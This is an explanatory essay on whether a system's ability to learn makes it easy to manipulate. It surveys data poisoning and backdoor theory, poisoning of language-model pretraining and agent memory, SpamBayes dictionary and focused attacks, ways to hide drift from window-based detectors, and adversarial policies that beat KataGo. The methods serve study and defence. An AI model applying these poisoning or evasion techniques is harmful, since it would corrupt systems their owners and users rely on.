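# Does the ability to learn make AI fragile? Adaptability and robustness to manipulation

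## Why being able to learn might make a system easy to manipulate

Machine learning is a way of building software that gets its behaviour from data. To block junk email, a programmer collects messages that people have marked as junk or wanted, and a training procedure works out which features go with which mark, so the programmer doesn't have to write the rule by hand. When junk mail changes, the programmer runs the procedure again on newer messages. Many systems keep updating without anyone stepping in. For example, bidding programs adjust to the results of past auctions, and chatbots keep notes on their users and use them the next day.

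In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) attribute machine learning's usefulness in computer security to how quickly it adapts to changing situations, but add, "That adaptability is also a vulnerability." An attacker who knows that a system learns from the data it encounters can manipulate that data to influence what it learns.

Here, adaptability means how quickly and how well a system improves its behaviour when it receives new, true information. Robustness to manipulation means how little anyone can change that behaviour for their own ends by feeding the system chosen inputs. By these definitions, a system can have plenty of both. The worry is that in practice a designer has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

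### The argument

The worry rests on three premises:

1. What a learning system does depends on the data it has met.
2. People other than the system's owner can write some of that data.
3. No test fully separates the honest data from the hostile data.

If all three hold, a rule loose enough to let in surprising truths will also let in some falsehoods. Tightening the rule keeps out more falsehoods but also some of the truths.

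It would be hard to deny that behaviour depends on data, since that is roughly what learning means. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, turned the point into mathematics. They define an agent's plasticity as the most information that can pass from its observations *O* to its later actions *A*, across whatever set of environments *e* one has in mind:

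$$\text{plasticity} = \max_{e} I(O \to A)$$

Plasticity measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. The same kind of formula, applied from actions to observations, gives empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will observe next. Agent and environment are symmetrical in this framework because each one's outputs are the other's inputs, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, the extent to which Bob's bets can influence Alice's play is both Alice's plasticity and Bob's empowerment. A machine that always gives the same output has zero plasticity, so nobody can steer it.

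The equality between a system's plasticity and its environment's power over it is weaker evidence that learning makes a system easy to manipulate than it sounds. It counts every influence, helpful or harmful, and it measures the power of the whole environment, while a real attacker usually controls only a small part of it. It also counts plain responsiveness. For example, a mail filter that never retrains still gives different answers to different messages, so its plasticity isn't zero. The proof does rule out a system that can respond to the world without the world having any influence over it. It leaves open whether a system could learn readily from teachers while giving liars almost no influence over it.

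For large systems, outsiders normally have access to the data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that usually no single entity controls all the data behind a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots run on. The data collections are often lists of links to files on other people's servers.

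The argument depends most on the third premise, which also needs the most care. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a small mark in the corner of a photograph. The attacker plants it by slipping marked, mislabelled examples into the training data, and defenders have usually tried to find those examples by looking for outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without some assumption about how the honest data is structured, the planted examples are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally. A few hundred photographs in which a yellow square goes with the label "cat" might be an attack, or might reflect where somebody's cat photographs came from. The paper also showed that if the planted pattern is assumed to be the strongest feature in the data, it is possible to build a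 detector that comes with guarantees and works in practice. Detection is therefore possible, but it relies on an assumption about what attacks look like, which may not hold.

Systems that keep learning over time are harder to protect from manipulation. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies a learner that receives data in successive batches, some of which an attacker corrupts. At each step, the learner minimises its error on the new batch plus a penalty for moving away from its previous state. If the attacker corrupts a steady share of the batches and shifts the data's average, there are cases in which no choice of penalty guarantees that the learner ever settles on the right answer, even when each corruption is limited in size, because a hostile shift looks statistically the same as a legitimate change in the world. Guarantees are possible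 again if the attacker corrupts only a fixed number of batches, however severely, or adds only limited noise that doesn't change the average.

Hu and Duan also point out that detecting attacks by looking for large updates is difficult, because a large update may come from an attack on a healthy model or from a clean batch of data correcting a damaged one. Their remedy compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier, which works against infrequent attacks.

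There is also an old result on how much hostile data is too much. Barreno and colleagues recount a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li, who supposed that an attacker has complete control over a fraction β of the training examples while the learner tries to get its error rate down to ε. In general the attacker can prevent this once

$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The more accurate the learning has to be, the less bad data it takes to spoil it. A designer who accepts errors in 10 per cent of cases loses the guarantee when about 9.1 per cent of the examples are hostile, but that threshold falls to just under 1 per cent if the designer accepts errors in only 1 per cent of cases.

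That theorem is about overall error. A backdoor can need a far smaller share of planted examples, because the model may stay accurate on everything else. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that for some models with more parameters than their task requires, the number of planted examples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so their share of the training data can approach zero. They trace the weakness to what they call memorization capacity, which is roughly how many unusual cases a model can store with arbitrary labels while still getting the ordinary cases right. A model can use the capacity that lets it learn rare, true exceptions to learn planted ones too. But some learning problems leave no such capacity, and for those Manoj and Blum prove that the kind of backdoor they study cannot succeed.

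### The channels a lesson can come through

A learning channel is any route by which experience changes a system's later behaviour. A simple filter may have one, but the kind of language model behind today's chatbots has at least five, and different people can supply the input to each.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing, to which anyone who publishes on the web may contribute. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that hold what it has learned. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), they usually train it to follow instructions, then to match human preferences, and more recently on tasks with checkable answers, such as code. A false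 lesson from the original web text has to persist through all of these stages to affect users.

Attackers can also manipulate a system through ratings if the company trains it on user feedback. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) points out that someone who supplies feedback while the system is learning can watch how it responds and choose the next false rating accordingly, and that such attackers can be much more powerful than those who can only tamper once with a fixed dataset before training starts.

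The remaining two channels do not change the model's weights. In-context learning is a model's use of examples or information in its current input, which may include a document or web page that a stranger wrote. A stored memory carries information from one session into later ones. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

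How widely a lesson spreads depends on how the system learns it. Everyone who uses a given model relies on the same weights, so a bad fine-tuning run can affect all of them at once. A false claim in a single conversation normally ends with that conversation. The reach of an error in memory falls between these two, and it can affect everyone who shares that memory.

### Kinds of attack, and things that only look like attacks

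Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. One is whether the attacker changes what the system learns. Poisoning does: it means manipulating a system through the data it learns from. Evasion exploits a weakness that the system already has and leaves its learning untouched. (Barreno and colleagues call these causative and exploratory attacks; NIST's guide uses the newer words.) Another axis is the kind of failure. In an integrity failure the system lets through or does something harmful that it should have stopped or refused. In an availability failure it blocks or refuses something legitimate. The last axis is how narrow the aim is, from one particular message to a whole class of them. Two options on each axis make eight kinds of attack. Their examples, all against a mail filter, show how different the first two axes make them:

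| | Integrity failure | Availability failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Harmless-looking mail that shares its words with a coming advert trains the filter to let the advert in | Junk mail padded with everyday words trains the filter to block everyday mail |
| **Evasion** | An advert with disguised wording gets past the filter as it stands | Junk mail that carries the victim's return address buries the victim in bounced messages and angry replies |

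Only the attacks in the top row depend on learning. A system that never changes after release escapes new poisoning but remains exposed to everything in the bottom row. A backdoor involves both rows, because the attacker must first tamper with the training data and later present the trigger.

Systems also go wrong without an attacker. A mail filter may train on an unrepresentative month of mail and start to make mistakes. NIST's guide distinguishes such flaws, including ordinary inaccuracy, from attacks. In an attack, somebody chose the input to get the result. The system may be unable to detect that difference, which is one more reason hostile data is hard to filter out.

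Neural networks can also forget what they have learned without anyone manipulating them. When a network learns a new task, the changes to its weights can overwrite what it learned for an old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Engineers describe a trade-off between stability and plasticity, in which a network that retains old skills tends to learn new ones poorly, and vice versa. An adversary can exploit forgetting, and Hu and Duan cite experiments in which poisoned data erased earlier learning. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes a different attack, which targets the ability to adapt by planting "learning blockers" meant to spoil later learning.

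### A worked example

Take a system that keeps a single number, its estimate of some quantity in the world. The estimate starts at 0. Each time a reading arrives, the estimate moves a fraction *a* of the way towards it:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + a \times (\text{reading} - \text{old estimate})$$

Now three readings of 10 come in. With *a* at 0.5, the estimate goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. With *a* at 0.05, it goes to 0.5, then 0.98, then 1.43. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the readings are true. If the quantity really has risen to 10, the quick learner is nearly right and the slow one is badly out of date. If someone is lying, the slow learner is misled less.

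Hu and Duan's penalty on movement has the same effect as a small *a*. For a single number estimated with squared error, a penalty of strength *h* is equivalent to *a* = 1/(1 + *h*), so *h* = 1 gives the quick learner and *h* = 19 the slow one. An infinite penalty freezes the estimate, and Hu and Duan freeze it when their detector flags a batch.

Learning more slowly gives less protection than one might expect. The slow learner's estimate also reaches 8.75, but after 41 false readings instead of three, so a patient attacker can still succeed. The slow learner also takes longer to recover. If three honest readings of 0 follow three false ones, the quick learner's estimate drops from 8.75 to 1.09, while the slow learner's drops only from 1.43 to 1.22. If one reading in five, at random, is a false 10 and the rest are honest 0s, both estimates average about 2 in the long run, because the fraction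 *a* affects how fast the estimate moves but not that average. The quick learner's estimate swings more widely around it.

Changing how the system combines its sources works better. If five sources each send a reading at every step, the system can take the median, which is the middle value once the readings are in order. When four honest sources report 0 and a liar reports 10, the mean is 2 and the median is 0. If the liar reports 1,000 instead, the mean rises to 200 but the median is still 0. If the world then changes and all five sources report 10, the median becomes 10 at once. The median therefore protects against a single liar without slowing the system's response to a change that every source can see.

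Statisticians measure a procedure's resistance to manipulation by its breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must corrupt to move the result to any value they like. An attacker needs to control only one source to do this to a mean, but three to do it to the median of five sources.

Taking the median can also discard a correct report. Suppose that only one of the five sources has noticed the change. It reports 10, the other four report 0, and the median stays at 0. The rule excludes this report just as it would exclude a lone false one, because it has no way to distinguish them. The rule also depends on the five sources being independent, so anyone who secretly controls three of them can set the result.

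The median's protection also doesn't carry over cleanly from one number to a large model. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) examines a many-number version of the median, used to combine the corrections computed from individual training examples. It limits how far hostile examples can push any single correction. But with enough parameters, many small pushes add up, and an attacker can still steer the trained model to any target. For the simple linear models in the proof, with plenty of honest examples, the protection fails once the number of parameters exceeds 169 times the square of the ratio of honest to hostile examples. At one hostile example per hundred honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. The theorem doesn't cover language models, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the five-source example.

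### What hardening costs, and the case for learning anyway

Barreno and colleagues expected every defence to involve a trade-off, in which a change that helps against the worst case generally makes a system less effective on average. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves a version of this for one defence, a penalty on how sharply a model's error changes when its input changes slightly. In a simplified mathematical version of a neural network, a stronger penalty weakens planted patterns but always reduces the network's capacity to fit its data. In the paper's experiments with image-recognition networks, a stronger penalty always lowered accuracy on new images.

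The amount of accuracy a system must give up for robustness is not fixed, though. When Granziol combined the penalty with the standard technique of training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, an attacker had to poison a much larger share of the images to succeed. Longer training also improved the trade-off. Vassilev and colleagues describe the trade-off as a frontier. A system on the frontier can gain robustness only by giving up accuracy, but a system that falls short of it can improve one without losing the other. A system that nobody has tuned with attackers in mind may therefore be able to become more robust with little or no loss of accuracy.

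In some theoretical work, robustness and learning go together. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) cites a result by Bousquet and Elisseeff that if swapping one training example hardly changes what a procedure learns, the procedure also does well on new data. Fitting every quirk of the training set is therefore bad for both learning and security. However, swapping one example is a very weak attack, and the result offers little assurance against an attacker who controls hundreds of examples.

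The strongest reply to this argument is that a system unable to learn cannot repair its weaknesses. Attackers probe fixed systems too, and a successful evasion can be repeated. Go programs that do not learn while they play, for example, can lose to the same trick game after game. Barreno and colleagues argue for adapting, even though they coined the warning. They describe a defender who runs several classifiers side by side and keeps shifting weight towards those with the best record. In some versions of this set-up, the defender's average regret (the gap between its losses and those of the best single classifier in hindsight) shrinks towards zero even if the attacker changes strategy every round. When one attack keeps succeeding, the defender can add a new classifier built to stop it.

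The disagreement seems to depend largely on which way of changing the system each side has in mind. Repairing a system requires some way to change it, but that way need not be open to the public. A mail filter adapts whether its owner retrains it on carefully checked mail or it trains on everything that arrives, but only the second method lets strangers directly influence what it learns. But the newest information about the world, including news of new attacks, tends to come from strangers.

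So "learning makes systems fragile" is too coarse a claim to test as it stands. For any particular system it breaks up into questions that have answers:

- Who can write to the channel? It might be the owner alone, paying customers, or anyone with a web page.
- How much does it take? The answer may be a share of the data or an absolute number, and the two can point in different directions. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a method for tuning language models on user preferences in which the number of preferences an attacker must control grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many false preferences, which is a tenth of the former share.
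- Does the change last, and does it spread to other users? A planted lesson can stay in a system and do little. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of false memories in AI agents, one pairing of model and memory system retrieved the planted text every time it could, yet the attacker's aim showed up in only 15 per cent of later tasks. With a different model on the same memory system, retrieval fell to 72 per cent and the attacker's success rose to 46 per cent.
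- What does hardening cost? The bill may come as slower learning, as true reports from lone sources that the system now ignores, or as legitimate requests that it now refuses.

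## A spam filter that retrains on its own mail

SpamBayes, a free spam filter downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, learns by counting the words in messages that users have sorted into spam and good mail. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* loosely describes the result as a list of words with probabilities attached, so that a message containing "Viagra" might have a 98 per cent chance of being spam. Because spam keeps changing, an organisation might retrain the filter every week on all the mail its staff received. Anyone who knows a staff member's address can then add to the training data by sending an email.

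### From word counts to a verdict

For each word *w*, the filter first works out a raw score by comparing how common the word is in spam and in good mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{\text{share of spam containing } w}{\text{share of spam containing } w + \text{share of good mail containing } w}$$

A word that appears in 2 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of good mail scores 0.67. Rare words cause trouble because a word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else scores 1. A score of exactly 0 or 1 would determine how a whole message is classified regardless of its other words, which *Give up on*, a post on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, calls "crazy in a statistical scheme".

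Gary Robinson's solution, set out in Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, was to mix the raw score with a prior belief:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N}\,x + \frac{N}{s+N}\,P(w)$$

Here *x* is the score the filter gives a word it has never seen, *N* is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* is the strength of the prior belief, measured in messages. When *N* equals *s*, the prior and the evidence count equally.

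The value of *s* sets how fast the filter learns. If *x* is 0.5, a word that has appeared only in spam reaches a score of 0.9 when *N* is four times *s*, which takes 4 messages if *s* is 1 and 40 if *s* is 10. A strong prior (a large *s*) therefore slows down an attacker trying to make an innocent word look like spam, but it slows down an honest user reporting a new kind of spam by the same amount. The developers set *s* at 0.45, so two messages are enough. Another post on the SpamBayes lists, *Experimental Ham/Spam imbalance setting*, notes that as *s* grows towards infinity, every message tends towards a score of 0.5. At that limit, nobody could poison the filter because it would not learn from any message.

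SpamBayes judges a message by up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It uses a standard statistical test to combine their scores into one number between 0 and 1. A message counts as good if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. If the filter uses only one word from a message, and that word scores 0.9, the message also scores 0.9, which is just within the "unsure" range. With two such words, the message scores 0.96 and counts as spam.

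### What 101 messages did

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes through its training data. Their attacker can send mail that the victim later trains on, and can control the text of the messages but not their headers. Every attack message goes into the training set labelled as spam.

The attack messages are correctly labelled as spam, so careful labelling by hand doesn't help. The harm comes from the ordinary words in them. If a spam message contains "quarterly", "invoice" and "regards", the filter treats each of those words as slightly more typical of spam.

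An attacker might want the filter to block good mail for two reasons. If enough good mail disappears, the user will stop using the filter and see all the adverts. Or the attacker may want to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In the terms of the last section, both are availability failures caused by poisoning, one broad and one narrow.

The broad version is called a dictionary attack. Each word's score depends only on that word's own counts, and raising a word's score can never lower a message's score. Adding words to an attack message therefore never weakens the attack, and the ideal message contains every possible word. Nelson and colleagues simulated that ideal and also tested two realistic word lists. One was an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts, which included slang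 and common misspellings. Their mail came from a public research collection of 92,189 messages, built around real email from Enron.

With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter useless. The Usenet list made it misfile 36 per cent of good mail. The plain dictionary did less damage, and the simulated ideal attack did much more.

In later tests on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, Barreno and colleagues found that before any attack the filter caught 80 per cent of spam and marked most of the rest as unsure. After a Usenet attack making up 1 per cent of the training mail, it caught 99 per cent. An administrator who watched only the catch rate would have thought the filter was improving, even though it still marked fewer than half of the good messages as good.

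Just 1 per cent of the messages can have such a large effect because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the attack messages are enormous. At 204 messages, or about 2 per cent of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. By word count, the attacker had written more than four-fifths of the training data.

The scoring formula shows why the word count matters. Suppose a word has appeared in 5 of 5,000 good messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. It is good evidence that a message is wanted, and with SpamBayes' own settings it scores 0.04. Now 101 attack messages arrive, each containing the word. The attacker has written about 1 per cent of all the mail but 101 of the 106 messages that contain the word, so its score rises to 0.95. The score of a word that appears in half of all mail would hardly change. The filter learns separate scores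 for tens of thousands of words, most of them from very few examples, and for nearly all of the rare words an attacker can send more messages containing the word than the honest mail does.

A stronger prior doesn't help much here:

| Strength of prior, *s* | Spam messages needed to bring a new spam word to 0.9 | Score of the rare good word before the attack | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
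| 0.45 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

At *s* = 10, the honest user already has to report a new spam word 40 times, and the attack still works. At *s* = 400, the attack fails on this word, but only because both scores fall in the band that SpamBayes ignores, so the word no longer counts as evidence.

The narrow version, which Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, needs far fewer words but some knowledge of the message to be blocked. The attacker guesses words that the message will contain, such as the names of a rival company and its products. In tests with 5,000 training messages and 300 attack messages, guessing 30 per cent of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the 20 targets. Partial guesses work because the spam score of a word in the attack messages rises sharply, while the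 score of a word the attacker missed falls only slightly, as the filter has now seen a little more spam without it.

It is less clear how much of this happened outside the laboratory. In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) pointed to a similar technical report from 2004 and said that spammers had not used such attacks in the four years since. Barreno and colleagues also say that the known attacks on working filters were mostly evasion. Some filters that use the same scoring method, such as SpamAssassin, make the learned score only one part of a larger system, which probably limits the damage.

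Mason also suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from any one message, which looks like a good defense against the dictionary attack. With a limit of 300 words, an attacker would need 300 messages to cover a 90,000-word list once, and more than 30,000 to repeat it 101 times. However, the filter would learn less from long legitimate messages. The limit would also do little against a focused attack, which only has to include the words of one expected email.

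### Rejecting harmful messages

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The more successful one, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then tests both on the same set of messages, whose correct labels are known. If the filter trained with the new message does much worse, the defender leaves that message out of the training set.

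In the first small trial, the filter trained on sets of 20 messages and was tested on sets of 50. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of good messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with larger sets and a cut-off based on how much ordinary messages vary. The defence again rejected every dictionary-attack message, but it removed only 7 per cent of focused-attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target message's words, and 25 per cent when the attacker knew them all. The table gives the share of target messages that still reached the inbox as good mail when attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training set.

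| Share of the target's words guessed | Delivered without the defence | Delivered with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Because the quiz consists of old mail, it can miss a focused attack, which damages the filter's verdict on one message that hasn't arrived yet and may not resemble anything in the quiz. A dictionary attack damages verdicts on almost everything, so the damage shows up in any sample. Making the quiz longer would help against a focused attack only if the extra messages resembled the target. The defence also relies on correct quiz labels and a mostly clean starting pool of mail.

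With no attack under way, the defence wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of honest messages. The share of good mail that the filter recognised fell from 97 to 95 per cent but, surprisingly, the share of spam it caught rose from 80 to 87 per cent. Some honest messages had apparently been making the filter worse at catching spam. This fits the idea that a system nobody has tuned may be able to gain robustness with little loss of accuracy.

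However, training took about 100 times as long in a version that the researchers had not tried to speed up.

The defence might throw out a user's correct report of a new type of spam. This is its most important drawback for adaptability, and Barreno and colleagues couldn't measure it. New spam may look unlike older spam and rather like some good mail, so learning from it might lower the quiz score, and the defence would then reject it. They say this "may or may not be an issue in practice". It would be an issue when the filter most needs to learn, because new types of spam are the reason for retraining it.

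### Moving the thresholds

The other defence keeps the poisoned word scores but changes the cut-offs the filter uses to classify mail. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both good mail and spam. If spam still tends to score higher, the filter could recover by replacing its fixed cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9 with ones that separate the two groups. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the mail, scored the other half, and used those scores to choose new cut-offs.

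This protected good mail. Even under heavy attack, the filter never labelled a good message as spam, and it marked only a moderate share as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1 per cent of the mail, so a user would have had to sort through nearly all the spam by hand. The thresholds had adapted, but the attack had distorted the word scores so badly that no pair of cut-offs tested could properly separate spam from good mail.

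### Real change and planted change

Any system that learns from a continuous stream of data faces a risk like that of rejecting a new type of spam. The data changes over time as shoppers' tastes change, sensors wear out, and spammers find new products to sell. Researchers call this concept drift. Many systems watch for it with a program called a drift detector. In a common design, the detector first gives a warning, and the system starts training a replacement model on the newest data. If the change continues, the detector gives a second signal and the system switches to the replacement.

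*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how an attacker could exploit this. When the real data is stable, planted data can set off a false alarm, and the system replaces a good model with one trained on the attacker's examples. When the real data is changing, planted data that contradicts the change can slow or cancel the system's adaptation. If people label only a few selected examples, planted data that looks new and interesting can also use up their time, even if they recognise all of it as fake.

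A detector that treated everything unfamiliar as hostile would stop these attacks, but it would also prevent the system from ever adapting. Korycki and Krawczyk instead assume that real changes become more common as the stream goes on, while attacks come in bursts and make up a small part of the data. This seems reasonable for a careless attacker, but a patient one could feed in false data slowly and steadily so that it looks like a real change.

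Five existing detectors were tested on 12 data streams, each with at least a million examples. One type of attack mislabelled individual examples, between 5 and 25 per cent of the total. As that share rose, the systems relying on these detectors became much less accurate, in many cases approaching random guessing.

The other type inserted groups of 250 artificial examples that were consistent with each other, like a real new trend, which makes them hard to remove as outliers. Even 100 groups would make up no more than 2.5 per cent of a stream, yet they made the systems do worse than random guessing with each of the five existing detectors.

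Korycki and Krawczyk also built their own detector, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data and measures how badly that description fits each new batch. Two additions limit the effect of bad data. One reduces the influence of extreme examples during training, which helped most against scattered wrong labels. The other switches off inputs that seem corrupted, which helped most against consistent groups of bad examples. With both additions, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

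This is good evidence that a detector can ignore a lot of bad data and still respond to real change. It is weaker evidence that a detector can resist attackers, because nobody in the experiment studied the new detector and looked for data that would fool it. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish an attack, which someone designs to do harm, from noise, which has no purpose. But their wrong labels were random, and ordinary data generators produced their artificial groups.

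An attacker who did study a detector might find changes that it would miss. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, examine the common kind of detector that compares two stretches of the stream, called windows. Suppose each window holds 100 messages and the stream alternates between 50 messages of one kind and 50 of another. Every window then contains 50 of each, wherever it starts, so the two windows always match and the detector raises no alarm, even though the mail changes completely every 50 messages.

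Hinder and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Given unlimited data, a detector that compares two neighbouring windows of equal length as they slide along the stream misses exactly those changes that repeat once per window length. A better statistical comparison doesn't help, because both windows contain the same mixture.

By the same theorem, a detector of this kind catches every possible change if and only if no changing pattern balances out across all the pairs of windows it compares. Combining detectors with different windows leaves fewer such patterns. For example, detectors with windows of 100 and 150 messages together still miss anything that repeats every 50 messages, but they catch the patterns that only one of them would miss.

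The blind spot can also be useful. In pressure readings from a water network, a detector with one-day windows kept reacting to weekends. With one-week windows, it ignored the weekly cycle and mainly detected a leak. A designer who knows which harmless changes to expect can choose windows that cancel them out, but anyone who knows the window length can hide a harmful change by making it repeat on the same cycle.

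### Guarantees against an attacker who watches

The defences so far try to identify bad data. Another approach is to assume that some will get through and calculate the most damage it could do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues do this for an attacker who sees the learner's state at every step and adapts to it. They give each incoming example a fixed chance, say 5 per cent, of coming from the attacker, and they limit how extreme a false example can be.

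Their method gives every possible state of the learner, θ, a number λ(θ), which one can think of as damage stored up for later. Write θ′ for the state after the next update and *z* for the attacker's example. Then the long-run average damage can't exceed

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big\{\text{damage}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

The expression adds the damage done now to the expected change in stored damage. Over many steps the changes in λ cancel, since each step begins where the last one ended, leaving the average damage. The bound holds for any choice of λ, so the mathematical task is to find one that makes the bound small. Because the maximum covers every state and every allowed false example, the guarantee holds for any strategy the attacker builds from those examples.

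Two settings of the learner affect the bound. One is the learning rate, the fraction *a* from the last section's worked example. The other is regularization, a penalty that keeps pulling the learner back towards a default, which in this case is zero. For a learner estimating an average, each update becomes

$$\text{new} = \text{old} + a\,(\text{reading} - \text{old}) - a\,\sigma\,\text{old}$$

where σ is the strength of the penalty. In the long run, the estimate settles around the average reading divided by 1 + σ. Suppose honest readings average 10, and one reading in ten is a false 30. Without a penalty the estimate settles around 12, so the attacker has shifted it by 2. With σ at 0.25 it settles around 9.6. Without the attacker it would have settled around 8, so the attacker's shift is now only 1.6, but the penalty itself has introduced an error of 2. As before, the learning rate doesn't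 change these averages, but an attacker who can watch the estimate swing can time false readings to make the swings larger.

Like SpamBayes' prior, the penalty pulls the learner towards a default. The prior's influence shrinks as the filter trains on more messages containing a given word, which is why 101 attack messages could outweigh it, whereas the penalty applies at every update without weakening.

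Regularization puts a firm limit on the weights of a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. If no example has a length greater than 1, the classifier's weight vector can never be longer than 1/σ, whether the training data is honest or malicious. Bose and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.003 to 0.06, which correspond to limits from about 333 down to 17.

A designer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Bose and colleagues make this an explicit choice by picking the settings that minimise

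$$\text{expected error on clean data} + \kappa \times \text{guaranteed limit on damage}$$

A larger κ gives more protection but worsens ordinary performance. The researchers choose settings for a new task by trying them on similar tasks. For example, they used pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9 to choose the settings for a learner that had to tell 1 from 7. With between 1 and 5 per cent of the examples poisoned, none of the three attacks they tried did more damage than the guaranteed maximum.

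Guarantees of this kind so far cover only estimating averages and simple linear classifiers, so they don't extend to a large neural network. They also assume that the honest data always comes from the same source with the same statistics, whereas an organisation retrains its spam filter because its mail changes. Hu and Duan's negative result, that no penalty is sure to work against a steady hostile shift, applies to the harder case where the honest data may be changing too.

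## Go programs that do not learn while they play

The attacks on spam filters worked by changing what the filter learned. An owner can prevent that by finishing all training before release, as is normal for programs that play the board game Go. The best-studied example is KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human. KataGo can't learn from its opponents, so it can be used to test how much a system is protected by not learning in use.

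### What KataGo learned, and what stays fixed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo's neural network mainly suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, which is roughly the number of positions examined per move.

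The program learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the moves the search selected and its estimates closer to the actual results. The better network then improved the next round of searches, and the cycle repeated.

According to KataGo's training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million games since November 2020, and strong new networks were added in March and April 2026. But once someone downloads a network, its weights stay the same, and nothing the program finds while searching during a game changes them. A malicious volunteer might upload bad training games, but an opponent can't change the weights by playing against the program.

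### Practising on a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. They assumed that the network would never change, so the attack was evasion rather than poisoning.

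The adversary trained much as KataGo had, with two main differences. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

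Training the first adversary took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

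So they trained another adversary against the patched version for 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14 per cent of KataGo's own training by their estimate. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at that setting. Even at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

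The adversary was otherwise a bad Go player and lost to human amateurs, but people could copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

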